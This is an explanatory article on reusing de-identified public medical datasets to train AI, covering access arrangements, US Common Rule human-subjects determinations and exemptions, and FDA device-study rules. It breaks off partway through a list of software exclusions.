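# Reusing De-identified Medical Datasets for AI: Human-Subjects Review and Representativeness

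## What public medical datasets are and which rules apply to reusing them

Public medical datasets are collections of patient records, scans or survey results that a hospital, government agency or research programme has stripped of names and opened to outside researchers. Developers train much medical artificial intelligence (AI) on them. For example, a radiographer may take a chest X-ray to find out why a patient is coughing, and a programmer may later use the same image to train software to recognise pneumonia. Using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for is usually called secondary use.

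Secondary use can wrong the people in a dataset if someone re-identifies them or uses their records in ways they would have refused. It can also harm people who were never in the dataset, when software trained on one group of patients makes errors about another. US research rules were developed to protect research subjects. They cover some secondary use but exclude much of it, and they contain little about the patients on whom the finished tool is eventually used.

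### Five widely used datasets

MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) holds routine-care records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, including laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnosis codes and bedside measurements. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, count 364,627 people who came to its emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Only 223,452 of them had a hospital stay and only 65,366 spent time in intensive care, so the number of usable records depends on the research question. A companion set of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, covers emergency patients from 2011 to 2016 only, and Johnson and colleagues warn that linking it to the main records can bias the sample.

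The best-known open collection of chest X-rays comes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH Clinical Center (2017) announced the release of over 100,000 images from more than 30,000 patients, many of them with advanced lung disease. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, gives the exact count as 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 people. The disease labels came from software that searched the text of radiology reports, so a "pneumonia" label reflects how the software interpreted a radiologist's wording.

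The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) differs from both hospital collections because staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention choose whom to invite. They select a sample to represent the civilian population living outside institutions. In a typical year, they interview about 5,000 people at home and examine them in mobile clinics. They deliberately invite people from some groups at higher rates than others, and publish a statistical weight for each participant so that analysts can correct for this. If a developer trains a model on the raw data without the weights, the training data will not match the population.

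All of Us, which NIH funds, recruits volunteers across the United States and aims to enrol a million or more. In June NIH (2026) announced that researchers could use data on more than 747,000 of them, including over 535,000 whole genome sequences and nearly 482,000 electronic health records. NIH counts 86% of these participants as members of communities historically underrepresented in biomedical research. These communities include women and older adults, so most of any random sample of Americans would qualify.

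UK Biobank follows 500,000 British volunteers. According to UK Biobank, 24% were in their forties when they joined, 34% in their fifties and 42% in their sixties, so it recruited no young adults. It reports that more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries use its data.

### Open, credentialed and controlled access

Researchers call all of these datasets public, but the arrangements for using them differ widely. For example, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) describes MIMIC-IV as "publicly available" in the same sentence that mentions a data use agreement (a contract setting out what a recipient may do with the data) and a compulsory training course.

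Anyone can download an open dataset without proving who they are. Open datasets include the NIH chest X-rays and the main NHANES files, though researchers must apply separately for the survey's more sensitive variables, such as detailed geography. Open data can still carry conditions. For example, anyone can download most datasets on PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC-IV, but they must follow each dataset's licence.

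Credentialed access requires a check on each applicant. For MIMIC, applicants submit details of themselves and their research, a staff member verifies that they have a legitimate interest in the data, and they complete a course on research with human data and sign the agreement (PhysioNet, *What is credentialing?*). Each user has to do this individually, so a professor with access cannot share the files with a class. PhysioNet says the wait is normally one to two weeks, but in June its staff warned of significant delays after changes in their research group (*Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026). PhysioNet also now blocks users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain datasets, under a US Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data (*Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*).

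Under controlled access, the data holder decides who may work with the data and on what conditions, and often keeps the data on its own computers. UK Biobank takes a separate application for each project. The All of Us Research Program combines public and restricted access. Its *All of Us Agreements and Policy Glossary* defines a Public Tier of summary statistics that anyone can browse, a Registered Tier of individual records with some detail blurred, and a Controlled Tier that adds genomic and other sensitive data. A further tier, Controlled Tier Plus, requires an extra application. The programme's *Data Access Framework* requires a researcher's institution to sign its own agreement first. The researcher then works inside the programme's cloud platform, where a board can audit projects and review suspected violations.

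These labels are not standard. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that promotes common rules for sharing genetic data, uses the terms public, registered and controlled access, according to *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation*. The survey *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* found that NIH-supported platforms all sort their data into two or three tiers but differ in what they put in each tier and what a user must do to get access. PhysioNet calls some of its own datasets "controlled-access" in its notice about blocked countries. A dataset's access conditions are therefore a better guide than its label.

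Access can also end. In April 2026 UK Biobank shut its research platform after someone offered participants' medical information for sale online in China. The data had gone to three research institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). UK Biobank's *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* blamed "clear breaches" of its access agreement. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), planned a phased reopening from September, only for institutions up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of old data. At first, they would not be able to download results. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) still describes a staged reopening. UK Biobank took no applications for new projects during the closure and aimed to accept them again in late 2026. Unlike a team with a downloaded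 copy, a team that builds a model on controlled data may therefore be unable to rerun its analysis when a journal or regulator asks.

### Why research review exists

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied syphilis in about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had the disease. The researchers did not tell the men their diagnosis and kept them from treatment to watch the disease run its course, even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study stopped after a 1972 newspaper story caused an outcry. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on research ethics, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

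The Belmont Report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, which in practice leads to informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing a study's risks against its likely benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The standard example of its violation is the Tuskegee study, which placed its burdens on poor Black men.

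These ideas became law in 1991 in the Common Rule, the federal policy protecting people in federally supported research. The policy relies mainly on informed consent, equitable selection of subjects and oversight by institutional review boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. It has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. An IRB can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

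The hospital's IRB reviewed the collection of records for MIMIC-IV, granted such a waiver of patient consent, and approved the plan to share the data. That review covered the making of the dataset, but a researcher who later downloads it starts a new project. Whether an IRB must review that project depends on the Common Rule's definitions, chiefly on whether the researcher can readily identify the patients.

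### Three questions about one project

Suppose a team at a US university trains a classifier to label chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, using a public dataset of 100,000 images. The team tests it on 5,000 images from a second public dataset and hopes to sell it to hospitals. Projects like this are common, and nobody on the team ever meets a patient. Early on, the team needs to know whether an institutional review board must review the project, whether the team may use the data this way, and whether the data suit the product.

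The university decides whether the project needs human-subjects review, normally through its IRB or the office that supports it. The Common Rule provides one test for this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has separate rules that matter here because the team wants to sell a diagnostic product.

Since September 2026, US agencies have used "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, under Executive Order 14434. Only the name changed. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* lists as examples an algorithm that predicts the likelihood of a disease and a system that detects cancer in CT scans, so a pneumonia classifier also counts as SI. NIH asks researchers to describe any such software in the study plan so that the IRB can review it properly.

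Whoever holds a dataset grants permission to use it, through a licence or a data use agreement, and the team's two datasets may have quite different terms. Google Cloud, which hosts a copy of the NIH X-rays, lists no restrictions on their use but requires users to credit the source. Johnson and colleagues want anyone who builds a model from MIMIC data to treat the model as sensitive and share it only under the same agreement as the original records. There is also the legal question of whether the hospital was entitled to release the records, which in the United States depends mostly on the health privacy law HIPAA.

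Before training begins, no review board has to decide whether the data suit the product, so the team must judge that itself. The FDA may examine the evidence later if the product comes before it as a device, and a careful hospital will ask about it before buying.

A favourable answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Adu Bonsu, who compared models that predict deaths in intensive care, reported that the study needed no IRB approval, but still had to complete the training and accept the data use agreements. Meeting these requirements did not show whether patients at one Boston hospital resemble patients elsewhere, so Adu Bonsu also had to evaluate the models on a second database, with admissions to 208 hospitals.

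### Two meanings of "reflect"

People who write about medical AI often say that data should reflect the patients. This can mean that the dataset should represent the intended-use population, the patients the tool is intended for, or that the researcher should consider and record where the dataset fails to represent them.

*NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*, on Academic Torrents, states that the dataset contains about 60% of all frontal chest X-rays in the hospital and is therefore expected to represent real patients better than earlier collections did. The 60% share is decent evidence that the dataset is representative of that hospital. But the hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, exists entirely for clinical research, and its patients are volunteers in clinical trials. They differ from people who walk into a community emergency department with a fever and a cough,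 who are the patients on whom the invented team's customers would use its classifier.

In *Prevalence of Multiple Chronic Conditions Among Adults in the All of Us*, Li, Dreisbach and colleagues (2025) examined the health records of 242,828 adults and found that about 76% had two or more chronic conditions. They also reported who these adults were (61% women, 69% with at least some college education, 92% with health insurance) and told readers to bear this in mind before applying the figure to the whole country. They counted only people with at least one diagnosis code on file, so anyone who had stayed away from doctors was missing. Reporting who was included does not correct the estimate, but it helps readers judge whether the figure is probably too high or too low.

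The pneumonia team would do the same by stating, for instance, how many people its 100,000 images show. If its training set resembles the NIH one, the images show closer to 30,000 people, all from a single hospital. STANDING Together, a set of 29 consensus recommendations published in December 2024, covers such record-keeping in detail.

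## Deciding whether a project is human-subjects research under the Common Rule

A university deciding whether a project needs human-subjects review works through the Common Rule's definitions in order. It first checks whether the rule, or its own policy, covers the work. It then checks whether the work is research, whether it concerns living people, and whether the researchers obtain private information from which they could readily identify those people. If the answer at any step is no, the Common Rule does not apply and there is no need to consult its exemptions. Some published papers mistakenly start with the exemptions.

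The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the current text of the Common Rule as *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Each department that adopted the rule has its own numbered copy, so two ethics statements can cite different numbers for the same provision. The HHS copy is 45 CFR 46, with definitions in section 46.102. The National Science Foundation's copy is 45 CFR 690 and the Defense Department's is 32 CFR 219, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

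### Whether the rule covers the work

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the department has adopted the rule (46.101(a)). Research funded by an NIH grant is a typical example. A university that does federally funded research gives the government a written assurance that it will comply (46.103(a)), and many universities apply the same standards to all their research, whatever the funding source. A university team without a grant should therefore check its institution's policy before starting. The head of a federal department makes the final decision on whether the rule covers an activity (46.101(c)), and since the 2017 revision that decision must be consistent with the Belmont Report.

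A company that pays for its own work and takes no federal money is normally outside the Common Rule, even if it trains a model on records with patients' names attached. HIPAA, state law or a contract may still forbid the work, and the FDA, which defines a human subject differently, may have its own requirements. In 2015 the government proposed extending the Common Rule to some clinical trials that receive no federal funds, but it dropped the idea from the final version because, HHS said, the proposal needed further deliberation. The extension would have made little difference to companies that analyse old records, because the rule defines a clinical trial as a study that assigns people to treatments or other interventions.

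For many companies, the first outside check on ethics comes from a journal. In *Exploring Ethics*, Yourell, McAlister and colleagues (2025) note that the law does not always require IRB approval for company research, but peer-reviewed journals typically do. They draw on their own experience in industry and academia and did not survey companies or journals, so they cannot say how strictly editors enforce this. Their best-known example is a 2012 Facebook experiment in which researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see how their moods changed. No IRB oversaw the study, and Facebook faced no legal consequences. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study and later printed an expression of concern about the lack of consent.

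### Whether the work is research

Under 46.102(l), research is a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether a project qualifies depends on what the investigators designed it to do, so whether the results are later published does not change its status.

The 2017 revision listed four kinds of activity that do not count as research: journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal justice work, and security operations. Training a classifier on hospital images fits none of them. The closest is public health surveillance, which would cover a health department monitoring a pneumonia outbreak but not a university team building a product. HHS considered adding certain quality-improvement activities to the list but decided not to, so a hospital that audits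 its own performance must apply the general definition to each project.

Whether validating an algorithm, meaning testing the finished algorithm on fresh data, counts as research depends on where the developer intends to use it, according to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS. The committee's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) addresses the argument that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research because it produces a working tool rather than generalizable knowledge. SACHRP found this argument sound only if the developer intends to use the algorithm on the original dataset and nowhere else. If the developer means to apply it to a wider community or to future data, SACHRP compares the work to developing a diagnostic test. Makers of laboratory tests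 have to try them on a sample of people before selling them for general use, and the committee wants the same degree of oversight for both.

The comparison is a good one, because when a team reports that its classifier finds nine out of ten pneumonias in a test set, a hospital cares only if the figure will hold for its own patients, and that is a general claim. The comparison is weaker on whether the results count as "knowledge". A company that validates a product and keeps the results private could argue that it has contributed nothing to anyone's knowledge, and SACHRP does not directly address that argument. Its test depends on where the developer will use the tool, which a review office can establish more easily than what the developer hopes to teach others. SACHRP's recommendations do not bind IRBs, but an office that followed this one would treat the pneumonia project as research because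 the team wants to sell its classifier to hospitals.

Classifying validation as research has a smaller effect than developers may fear, because the rule's other definitions still exclude much of it. SACHRP expected only a subset of AI studies to need review under the rule.

### Whether it concerns living people

Under the Common Rule, a human subject must be a living individual (46.102(e)(1)), so the rule does not cover a project that uses only the records of people who have died. Few medical datasets contain only such records. Intensive-care datasets include many patients who died in hospital and many who went home, and a researcher working with de-identified records cannot tell which of those who went home have since died. It is sensible to assume that a dataset includes living people unless its source shows otherwise.

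A living person becomes a human subject when an investigator obtains information about them through an intervention, such as drawing blood, or an interaction, such as an interview, and then analyses it. A person also becomes a human subject when an investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information about them, whoever collected it. Secondary use of hospital data falls under the second case.

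The effect of removing names depends on how the researcher got the data. A researcher who X-rays volunteers for a study has human subjects even if they delete every name before the analysis, because they dealt with the volunteers directly. If the researcher instead receives X-rays without names that a hospital took for its own purposes, the project may have no human subjects.

The definition also refers to a person "about whom" the investigator obtains information. By SACHRP's reasoning, a named patient's X-ray meets this part of the definition even if a machine-learning team uses it only as one example among thousands and doesn't want to learn anything about the patient. SACHRP rejected a version of the opposite argument that involved photographs of faces taken from websites. In its view, the drafters never meant reviewers to ask whether identifiable information is really "about" the person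 it comes from, and making them do so would add a burden for no good reason.

The information must also be private, which includes anything a person provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public. The rule's example is a medical record, so hospital data usually meets this part of the test.

### When an investigator can readily identify someone

Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows or could "readily" ascertain whose it is, or if the person's identity is attached to it (46.102(e)(5)). Most decisions about public medical datasets depend on this clause.

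Whether data are identifiable depends on the investigator as well as the data. An X-ray with a serial number is identifiable to the hospital's records department, which can look the number up, but not to a programmer in another state who cannot. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* gives the example of fingerprints, which are not identifiable under the rule to an investigator who neither has nor knows the code linking them to people. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same is true of a genome sequence without a name or address, although a genome is unique to one person (identical twins aside).

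The word "readily" loosens the test further, because identification need not be impossible. The rule sets no probability threshold and doesn't list details to remove, and agencies must re-examine the meaning of identifiability at least every four years. Teams often cite a hospital's de-identification of the records under HIPAA. That is good evidence, but HIPAA's standard concerns what the hospital removed or how an expert judged the risk, while the Common Rule's concerns whether this particular investigator could readily identify someone. For example, a doctor on the team who treated some of the patients might recognise an unusual case in a file that meets HIPAA's standard.

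The 2017 revision added the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject. SACHRP reads this as recognising that researchers can produce identifiable information by combining datasets that don't identify anyone on their own. A project can therefore start outside the Common Rule and come under it when the team links its images to another source.

### Coded data

Hospitals often replace each name with a number and keep a key that matches numbers to names. The resulting data are coded, not anonymous, because someone with the key can still identify the patients, though the researchers who receive the data may be unable to.

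Guidance from HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule, treats secondary research on coded data as involving no human subjects if the investigators cannot readily find out who the people are. It gives three examples of arrangements that would achieve this:

- The investigators and the holder of the key agree that the holder will not release it to them under any circumstances while the patients are alive.
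- A data repository has written policies, approved by an IRB, that forbid releasing the key to the investigators.
- Some other legal requirement forbids it.

An IRB does not have to approve the first kind of agreement. Michigan State University's (2026) flowchart for its own researchers adds the simplest option, having someone destroy the key before the research begins.

OHRP considers anyone involved in conducting the research an investigator. A hospital employee who only supplies coded data is not an investigator. If the same employee also helps to interpret the results or becomes an author of the paper, OHRP regards that work as human-subjects research. Michigan State University's flowchart therefore first separates providers who are "solely providing" data from those who collaborate. A common arrangement in medical AI counts as collaboration because the radiologist who exports the images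 and keeps the key in case of queries also becomes a co-author of the paper.

A finding that a project using coded data is not human-subjects research can also stop applying. If an investigator learns a patient's identity by accident, or decides for an unforeseen reason that it is important to contact someone, the project involves human subjects from that point, and an IRB must review it unless an exemption applies.

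### Not human-subjects research, and exempt research

People often confuse two findings that both usually allow a researcher to proceed. A project is not human-subjects research if it fails one of the definitions above. A project is exempt if it meets all of them and fits a category in 46.104 that excuses it from most of the rule. OHRP recommends checking the definitions before the exemptions, since exemptions apply only to research that involves human subjects.

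| Finding | Provision | What the Common Rule still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Not research | 46.102(l) | Nothing |
| Research without human subjects | 46.102(e) | Nothing |
| Exempt research | 46.104(d) | Compliance with the conditions of the category, sometimes including limited IRB review |
| Non-exempt research | 46.109, 46.111, 46.116 | IRB approval, and informed consent unless the IRB waives it |

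OHRP's 2008 guidance on coded data contains the clearest example, in which an investigator wants to compare two arthritis drugs using patients' records. OHRP replaced this guidance in 2018, but HHS still posts the 2008 version.

If the treating physician sends coded results and agrees never to release the key while the patients are alive, the investigator's study has no human subjects. If the investigator goes to the clinic, reads the named charts and records only age, sex, diagnosis, treatment and health after six months, the study has human subjects because the investigator saw who the patients were. It is still exempt because the notes cannot be linked to anyone. If the investigator reads the same charts but records the results with a code, the study has human subjects and, according to the 2008 guidance, is not exempt.

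The scientific question is the same in each case, and the final spreadsheets might look almost the same. The cases differ in whether the investigator ever had the names and whether the notes can be linked back to them.

### Exemption 4

The exemption that matters most for reused data is 46.104(d)(4), usually known as exemption 4. It covers secondary research on *identifiable* private information or biospecimens without consent. A study qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

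- The identifiable information is publicly available (46.104(d)(4)(i)).
- The investigator records the information so that nobody could readily identify the subjects from it, directly or through a code, and neither contacts them nor re-identifies them (46.104(d)(4)(ii)).
- The study consists only of collecting and analysing identifiable health information, and HIPAA regulates the investigator's use of it as research, health care operations or public health activity (46.104(d)(4)(iii)).
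- A federal agency, or someone acting for it, does the research with information that the government generated or collected for purposes other than research, and handles any identifiable information under specified federal privacy laws (46.104(d)(4)(iv)).

The exemption for publicly available information applies only when that information is identifiable. The NIH chest X-rays carry no names, so a team that downloads them does not need the exemption. The rule does not define "publicly available", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers identifiable data that anyone may apply for but not everyone receives.

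The condition about recording without identifiers covers an investigator who reads named charts and takes anonymous notes. It is also the condition people most often cite for data that never contained names, but it does not apply to such data. The exemption requires the investigator to promise not to re-identify anyone, and an investigator who breaks that promise loses the exemption.

The HIPAA condition exists to avoid regulating the same work twice, according to the Congressional Research Service. A hospital researcher whose work meets it doesn't have to follow the Common Rule but still has to follow HIPAA, which generally requires the patient's authorization or a waiver from an IRB or privacy board before a hospital uses identifiable records for research. The 2008 arthritis guidance predates this condition, so an investigator who works for the clinic, reads its charts and keeps a code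 might now be exempt if HIPAA governs that use of the records.

The condition for federal data mainly concerns government analysts and their contractors. An academic who downloads a de-identified government survey for their own project does not need it.

Until the 2018 Requirements took effect, Exemption 4 covered only "existing" data, which OHRP took to mean data that already existed when the researcher proposed the study to the institution or IRB. The revised exemption drops that word, as UNC-Chapel Hill points out, so a team can now plan to use X-rays that a hospital has not yet taken, provided the hospital will take them for its own reasons. This helps machine-learning developers, who often want to retrain a model on new records every few months. SACHRP has complained that AI researchers are taking advantage of exemptions that were not written with such work in mind.

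Older papers cite the old exemption as 46.101(b)(4). That citation may also be correct in a recent paper, because the earlier version of the rule still governs a study that an institution found exempt before January 21, 2019, unless the institution chose to move the study to the new version.

### Broad consent

Two further exemptions allow researchers to keep and reuse identifiable data with the patients' agreement. Exemption 7 covers storing the data for later research, and exemption 8 covers the later research. Both depend on broad consent, in which a person agrees in advance to future studies not yet specified. The person must be told in general terms what kinds of research might be done, what information researchers might use, whether they might share it, and what kinds of institution might do the research.

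Exemptions 7 and 8 both require a limited IRB review. For exemption 7, the IRB checks that the holder of the data properly obtained and documented broad consent. For exemption 8, it checks that the new study falls within what people agreed to and that the team will protect their privacy. The study plan for exemption 8 also may not include returning individual results to participants. Broad consent is optional, and a researcher may instead remove the identifiers, ask for consent to one particular study, or ask the IRB to waive consent. A team using a public de-identified dataset will not normally need either exemption.

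### Ethics statements that confuse the findings

Most medical papers include a short statement about ethics review, which is often the only public evidence of how the project was classified. Some of these statements make no sense as written. The examples below show how such errors arise, but are too few to show how common the errors are.

In *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients*, Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the medical histories of over 400,000 people to predict illnesses linked to obesity. They work for a company, Zephyr AI, and licensed insurance claims and health records, de-identified under HIPAA, from Optum. In their ethics statement, they say that the research does not meet the definition of human-subjects research in 46.102 and is exempt under 46.104(d)(4). These claims contradict each other, because only human-subjects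 research can be exempt.

The claim that the study does not meet the definition of human-subjects research is almost certainly correct. The paper describes data without names, addresses or record numbers, and the researchers had no contact with patients. It names Zephyr AI as the study's sponsor, so if no federal money was involved, the Common Rule probably did not cover the work anyway. The paper does not mention any IRB or office that made the finding.

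The mistake changed nothing here, since no review was necessary on any reading. But it leaves the reader unsure whether anyone on the team saw identifiable records, because "exempt" implies that somebody did and "not human-subjects research" implies that nobody did.

In *First-Day Glycemic Exposure and 28-Day Mortality in the ICU*, Odera, Blas Achic and colleagues (2026) used intensive-care records from a consortium of US hospitals. They repeat the same sentence for each of fourteen institutions, stating that its review board waived approval and consent because the data were "Exempt or Not Human Subjects Research". The sentence does not specify which of the two findings each board made.

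Boards may have given different answers simply because they were considering different stages of the work. If so, the stages should have been reported separately. Building the shared dataset meant handling patients' records, which could well have been human-subjects research, exempt or otherwise. Analysing the finished dataset was a different project, done by people who report that they saw no identifiable private information. The word "waived" adds to the confusion, because an IRB waives consent for research that would otherwise need it under the Common Rule. Neither an exempt study of this kind nor a study without human subjects needs that consent.

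*Personalized Combination of a Ketogenic Diet and Low-Dose Semaglutide for Cardiometabolic Health* (Parker, Morris and colleagues, 2026) is a subtler example. It reports an analysis of seven patients' records, which the researchers' university IRB found exempt under 46.104(d)(4). The paper wrongly describes this provision as being for "secondary research using de-identified data". The finding may still be right, because the paper lists a metabolic clinic among its affiliations. If a clinician who handled the named records was also an investigator, the study had human subjects and needed an exemption.

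Computer scientists who submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, fill in a checklist that includes a question about IRB approval for research with human subjects. Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) answered "N/A" for *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, which builds a test of spatial reasoning from 2,375 CT scans in public datasets. Their reasons were that they had enrolled no one and collected no new patient data, that the scans were public and de-identified, and that the original projects had ethical approval.

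The answer is very likely correct, but only because the records are de-identified. A project that uses old records with names on them involves human subjects even if the team collects nothing new and enrols nobody. Approval of the original data collection, such as MIMIC-IV's, does not cover a new project either. Under the checklist's instructions, "N/A" means that the paper involves no research with human subjects, so it is the wrong answer for an exempt study, which still involves human subjects.

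Trinh and colleagues also had three radiologists check the questions, and explain that all three were co-authors. If the team had recruited outside radiologists and measured how well they read the scans, those radiologists could have been human subjects, because the researchers would have been collecting information about living people by interacting with them. Teams that focus on the patients in a dataset can overlook the doctors they recruit to test the software.

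### Who should decide, and what to record

OHRP recommends, but does not require, that each institution name a person or office to decide whether research on coded data involves human subjects, and that investigators not make that decision alone. The government also proposed in 2015 to prescribe how institutions decide that a study is exempt, but dropped the proposal in 2017. Procedures therefore differ between institutions, with some letting researchers answer a questionnaire and others asking for a form.

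It is still worth asking the office whether a project is human-subjects research, because investigators want to start work and may not know that a colleague's access to the key can make the data identifiable. Yourell and colleagues also recommend that companies have an IRB check how well identifiers were removed from de-identified data. The Common Rule does not require that, but a company that hopes to publish may find it easier to get that review before the study than after it.

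The record of this decision can be short. It should list the datasets and their versions, who supplied them and in what form, whether a re-identification key exists, who holds it, and what prevents the team from getting it. It should also name the funder and everyone on the team, including any clinician connected with the source hospital. It should then give one finding, with the section number of the rule, the date, and the person or office that made it. It is also useful to note that the question would reopen if the team linked the data to another source, added a collaborator, gained access to the key, or recognised a patient.

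Once the pneumonia team has that, the ethics statement is easy to write. It might read: "The university's research protection office determined that this project is not human-subjects research under 45 CFR 46.102(e), because the investigators obtained only de-identified images and could not readily identify any patient."

### Five cases

In the first case, the pneumonia team is as already described and has an NIH grant. Its work is research because it is building a tool for patients at other hospitals. Some of the people in its training and test images are presumably alive. But both sets came without names, nobody on the team has a key linking the images to patients, and nobody on it worked at the hospitals that released them. The project is therefore not human-subjects research, and Exemption 4 is irrelevant. If a programmer noticed a patient's name printed in the corner of an image, the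 team would have to consult the human-subjects office again.

Suppose that the test images come from the university's own hospital, with codes in place of names, and that a radiologist on the team keeps the spreadsheet that matches codes to patients. The project has human subjects, even if the programmers never open the spreadsheet, because the radiologist is also an investigator. It does not meet the condition about recording without identifiers, because the codes link the images to patients. It might meet the HIPAA condition if HIPAA governs everything the team does with the images, but not if the programmers work in a part of the university that HIPAA does not cover.

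An IRB would then have to review the project. SACHRP expects boards to treat most such studies as minimal risk and to waive consent. Minimal-risk status would allow expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member decides without a full meeting. The team could avoid these requirements by arranging, before it receives any images, for hospital staff outside the project to hold the key and agree never to release it. The radiologist would also need to have no other way to look patients up.

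A start-up uses its investors' money to license de-identified insurance records and trains a model to predict hospital admissions. Because the project is privately funded, the Common Rule does not cover it, and would not even if the records included names. The company should say that the rule does not apply rather than call the study exempt, because exemptions are for research the rule would otherwise cover. If a professor with a federal grant for the project joins the analysis, the professor's university will need to decide for itself whether the work is human-subjects research.

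A graduate student with permission to use a hospital's charts reads the records of pneumonia patients and copies out age, sex, X-ray result and outcome, with no names or codes. She plans to include patients admitted over the next twelve months. Her study involves human subjects because she sees who the patients are, and the definition applies to student investigators too. The study is exempt under 46.104(d)(4)(ii) so long as she does not contact the patients or try to re-identify them. Under the old wording, it would not have been exempt because it includes patients who have not yet been admitted.

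Finally, a hospital that has bought the pneumonia classifier compares its output with radiologists' readings of last month's X-rays to decide whether to renew the contract. The staff see every patient's name, but they are making a purchasing decision for one hospital, so the comparison is probably not research, though this is the least certain of the five cases. The better reading of SACHRP is that it was writing about people who build tools, and this hospital is only checking one. A strict reader could still object that the hospital will go on using the classifier on new patients, which goes beyond the original data. If the staff design the comparison so that other hospitals can rely on the results, it becomes research with human subjects, and they should ask the review office whether the HIPAA condition exempts it.

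## Checking whether FDA rules require review of de-identified data

A project outside the Common Rule can still need IRB review, because the FDA has separate rules for research on the products it regulates. The Common Rule applies mainly to federally funded studies, but the FDA's rules depend on what a study tests, so they also bind companies that take no federal money. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federally funded study of a medical product may have to follow both. The FDA's rules matter for public datasets because the Common Rule excludes data from which the investigators cannot readily identify anyone, and the FDA's definitions contain no such exclusion.

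In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told HHS to harmonise the two sets of rules as far as possible. The FDA proposed changes in September 2022 but had not finalised them by April 2026.

### Clinical investigations and subjects

The FDA's rules are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 50 covers informed consent, part 56 covers IRBs, and part 812 covers studies of medical devices.

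Parts 50 and 56 define a clinical investigation as an experiment that involves a "test article", meaning a product the FDA regulates, and at least one human subject. In addition, either the law must require an application to the FDA before the study starts, or someone must intend to submit the results to the FDA later, or hold them for its inspection, as part of an application for a research or marketing permit. A human subject is someone who takes part in the research by receiving the test article or serving as a control.

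Part 812 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational Device Exemptions*, has different wording. It defines an investigation as research on people that tests how safe or effective a device is, even if nobody plans to send the results to the FDA. A subject is a person "on whom or on whose specimen" someone uses the device under study, or a control. If a laboratory runs a patient's leftover blood through an experimental test, the patient is a subject despite never meeting the researchers. The definition does not mention images or records, and most of the disagreement about medical AI is about whether a stored scan should count the same way as a stored specimen.

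A sponsor needs FDA approval before beginning a study of a device that poses a significant risk. For other devices, IRB approval replaces FDA approval, and the sponsor has fewer requirements to meet. Part 812 exempts many diagnostic devices from nearly all of these requirements if the testing is noninvasive, puts no energy into the subject, and does not lead to a diagnosis without confirmation by an established method. Those studies still need IRB review because parts 50 and 56 still apply.

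### Specimens that nobody can identify

Makers of laboratory tests often use specimens left over from patients' care that hospitals would otherwise throw away. FDA's *Guidance on Informed Consent for In Vitro Diagnostic Device Studies* (2006) treats studies of these specimens in support of an application as human-subjects research, even if nobody can identify the donors. The rules then required consent from every donor and did not let an IRB waive it. Manufacturers complained that they often could not find the donors.

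The agency responded by saying it would not enforce the consent requirement if a study met certain conditions. It had to be impossible for anyone connected with the study, including the sponsor, to link a specimen to a person. The staff treating the patients had to be separate from the staff running the study, and test results could not go back to a patient's doctor. The FDA reasoned that the donors faced no new medical risk, since the hospital had already taken the specimens and nobody would treat them on the basis of an experimental result.

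FDA did not relax the requirement for IRB review, and it reminded manufacturers of this in *Studies Using Leftover, Deidentified Human Specimens Require IRB Review* (2021). According to that letter, the requirement covers data that support a marketing application or another submission to the agency.

FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) made consent less of an obstacle by allowing an IRB to waive it for a clinical investigation that poses no more than minimal risk and has appropriate safeguards.

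### When software is a medical device

The device rules matter to an AI developer only if the software is a device. In US law, a device includes a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the developer's stated purpose counts for more than the technology. The Cures Act excluded several kinds of software, including programs for billing and scheduling, wellness apps that make no reference to disease, and electronic patient records. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient, if it meets all of these conditions:

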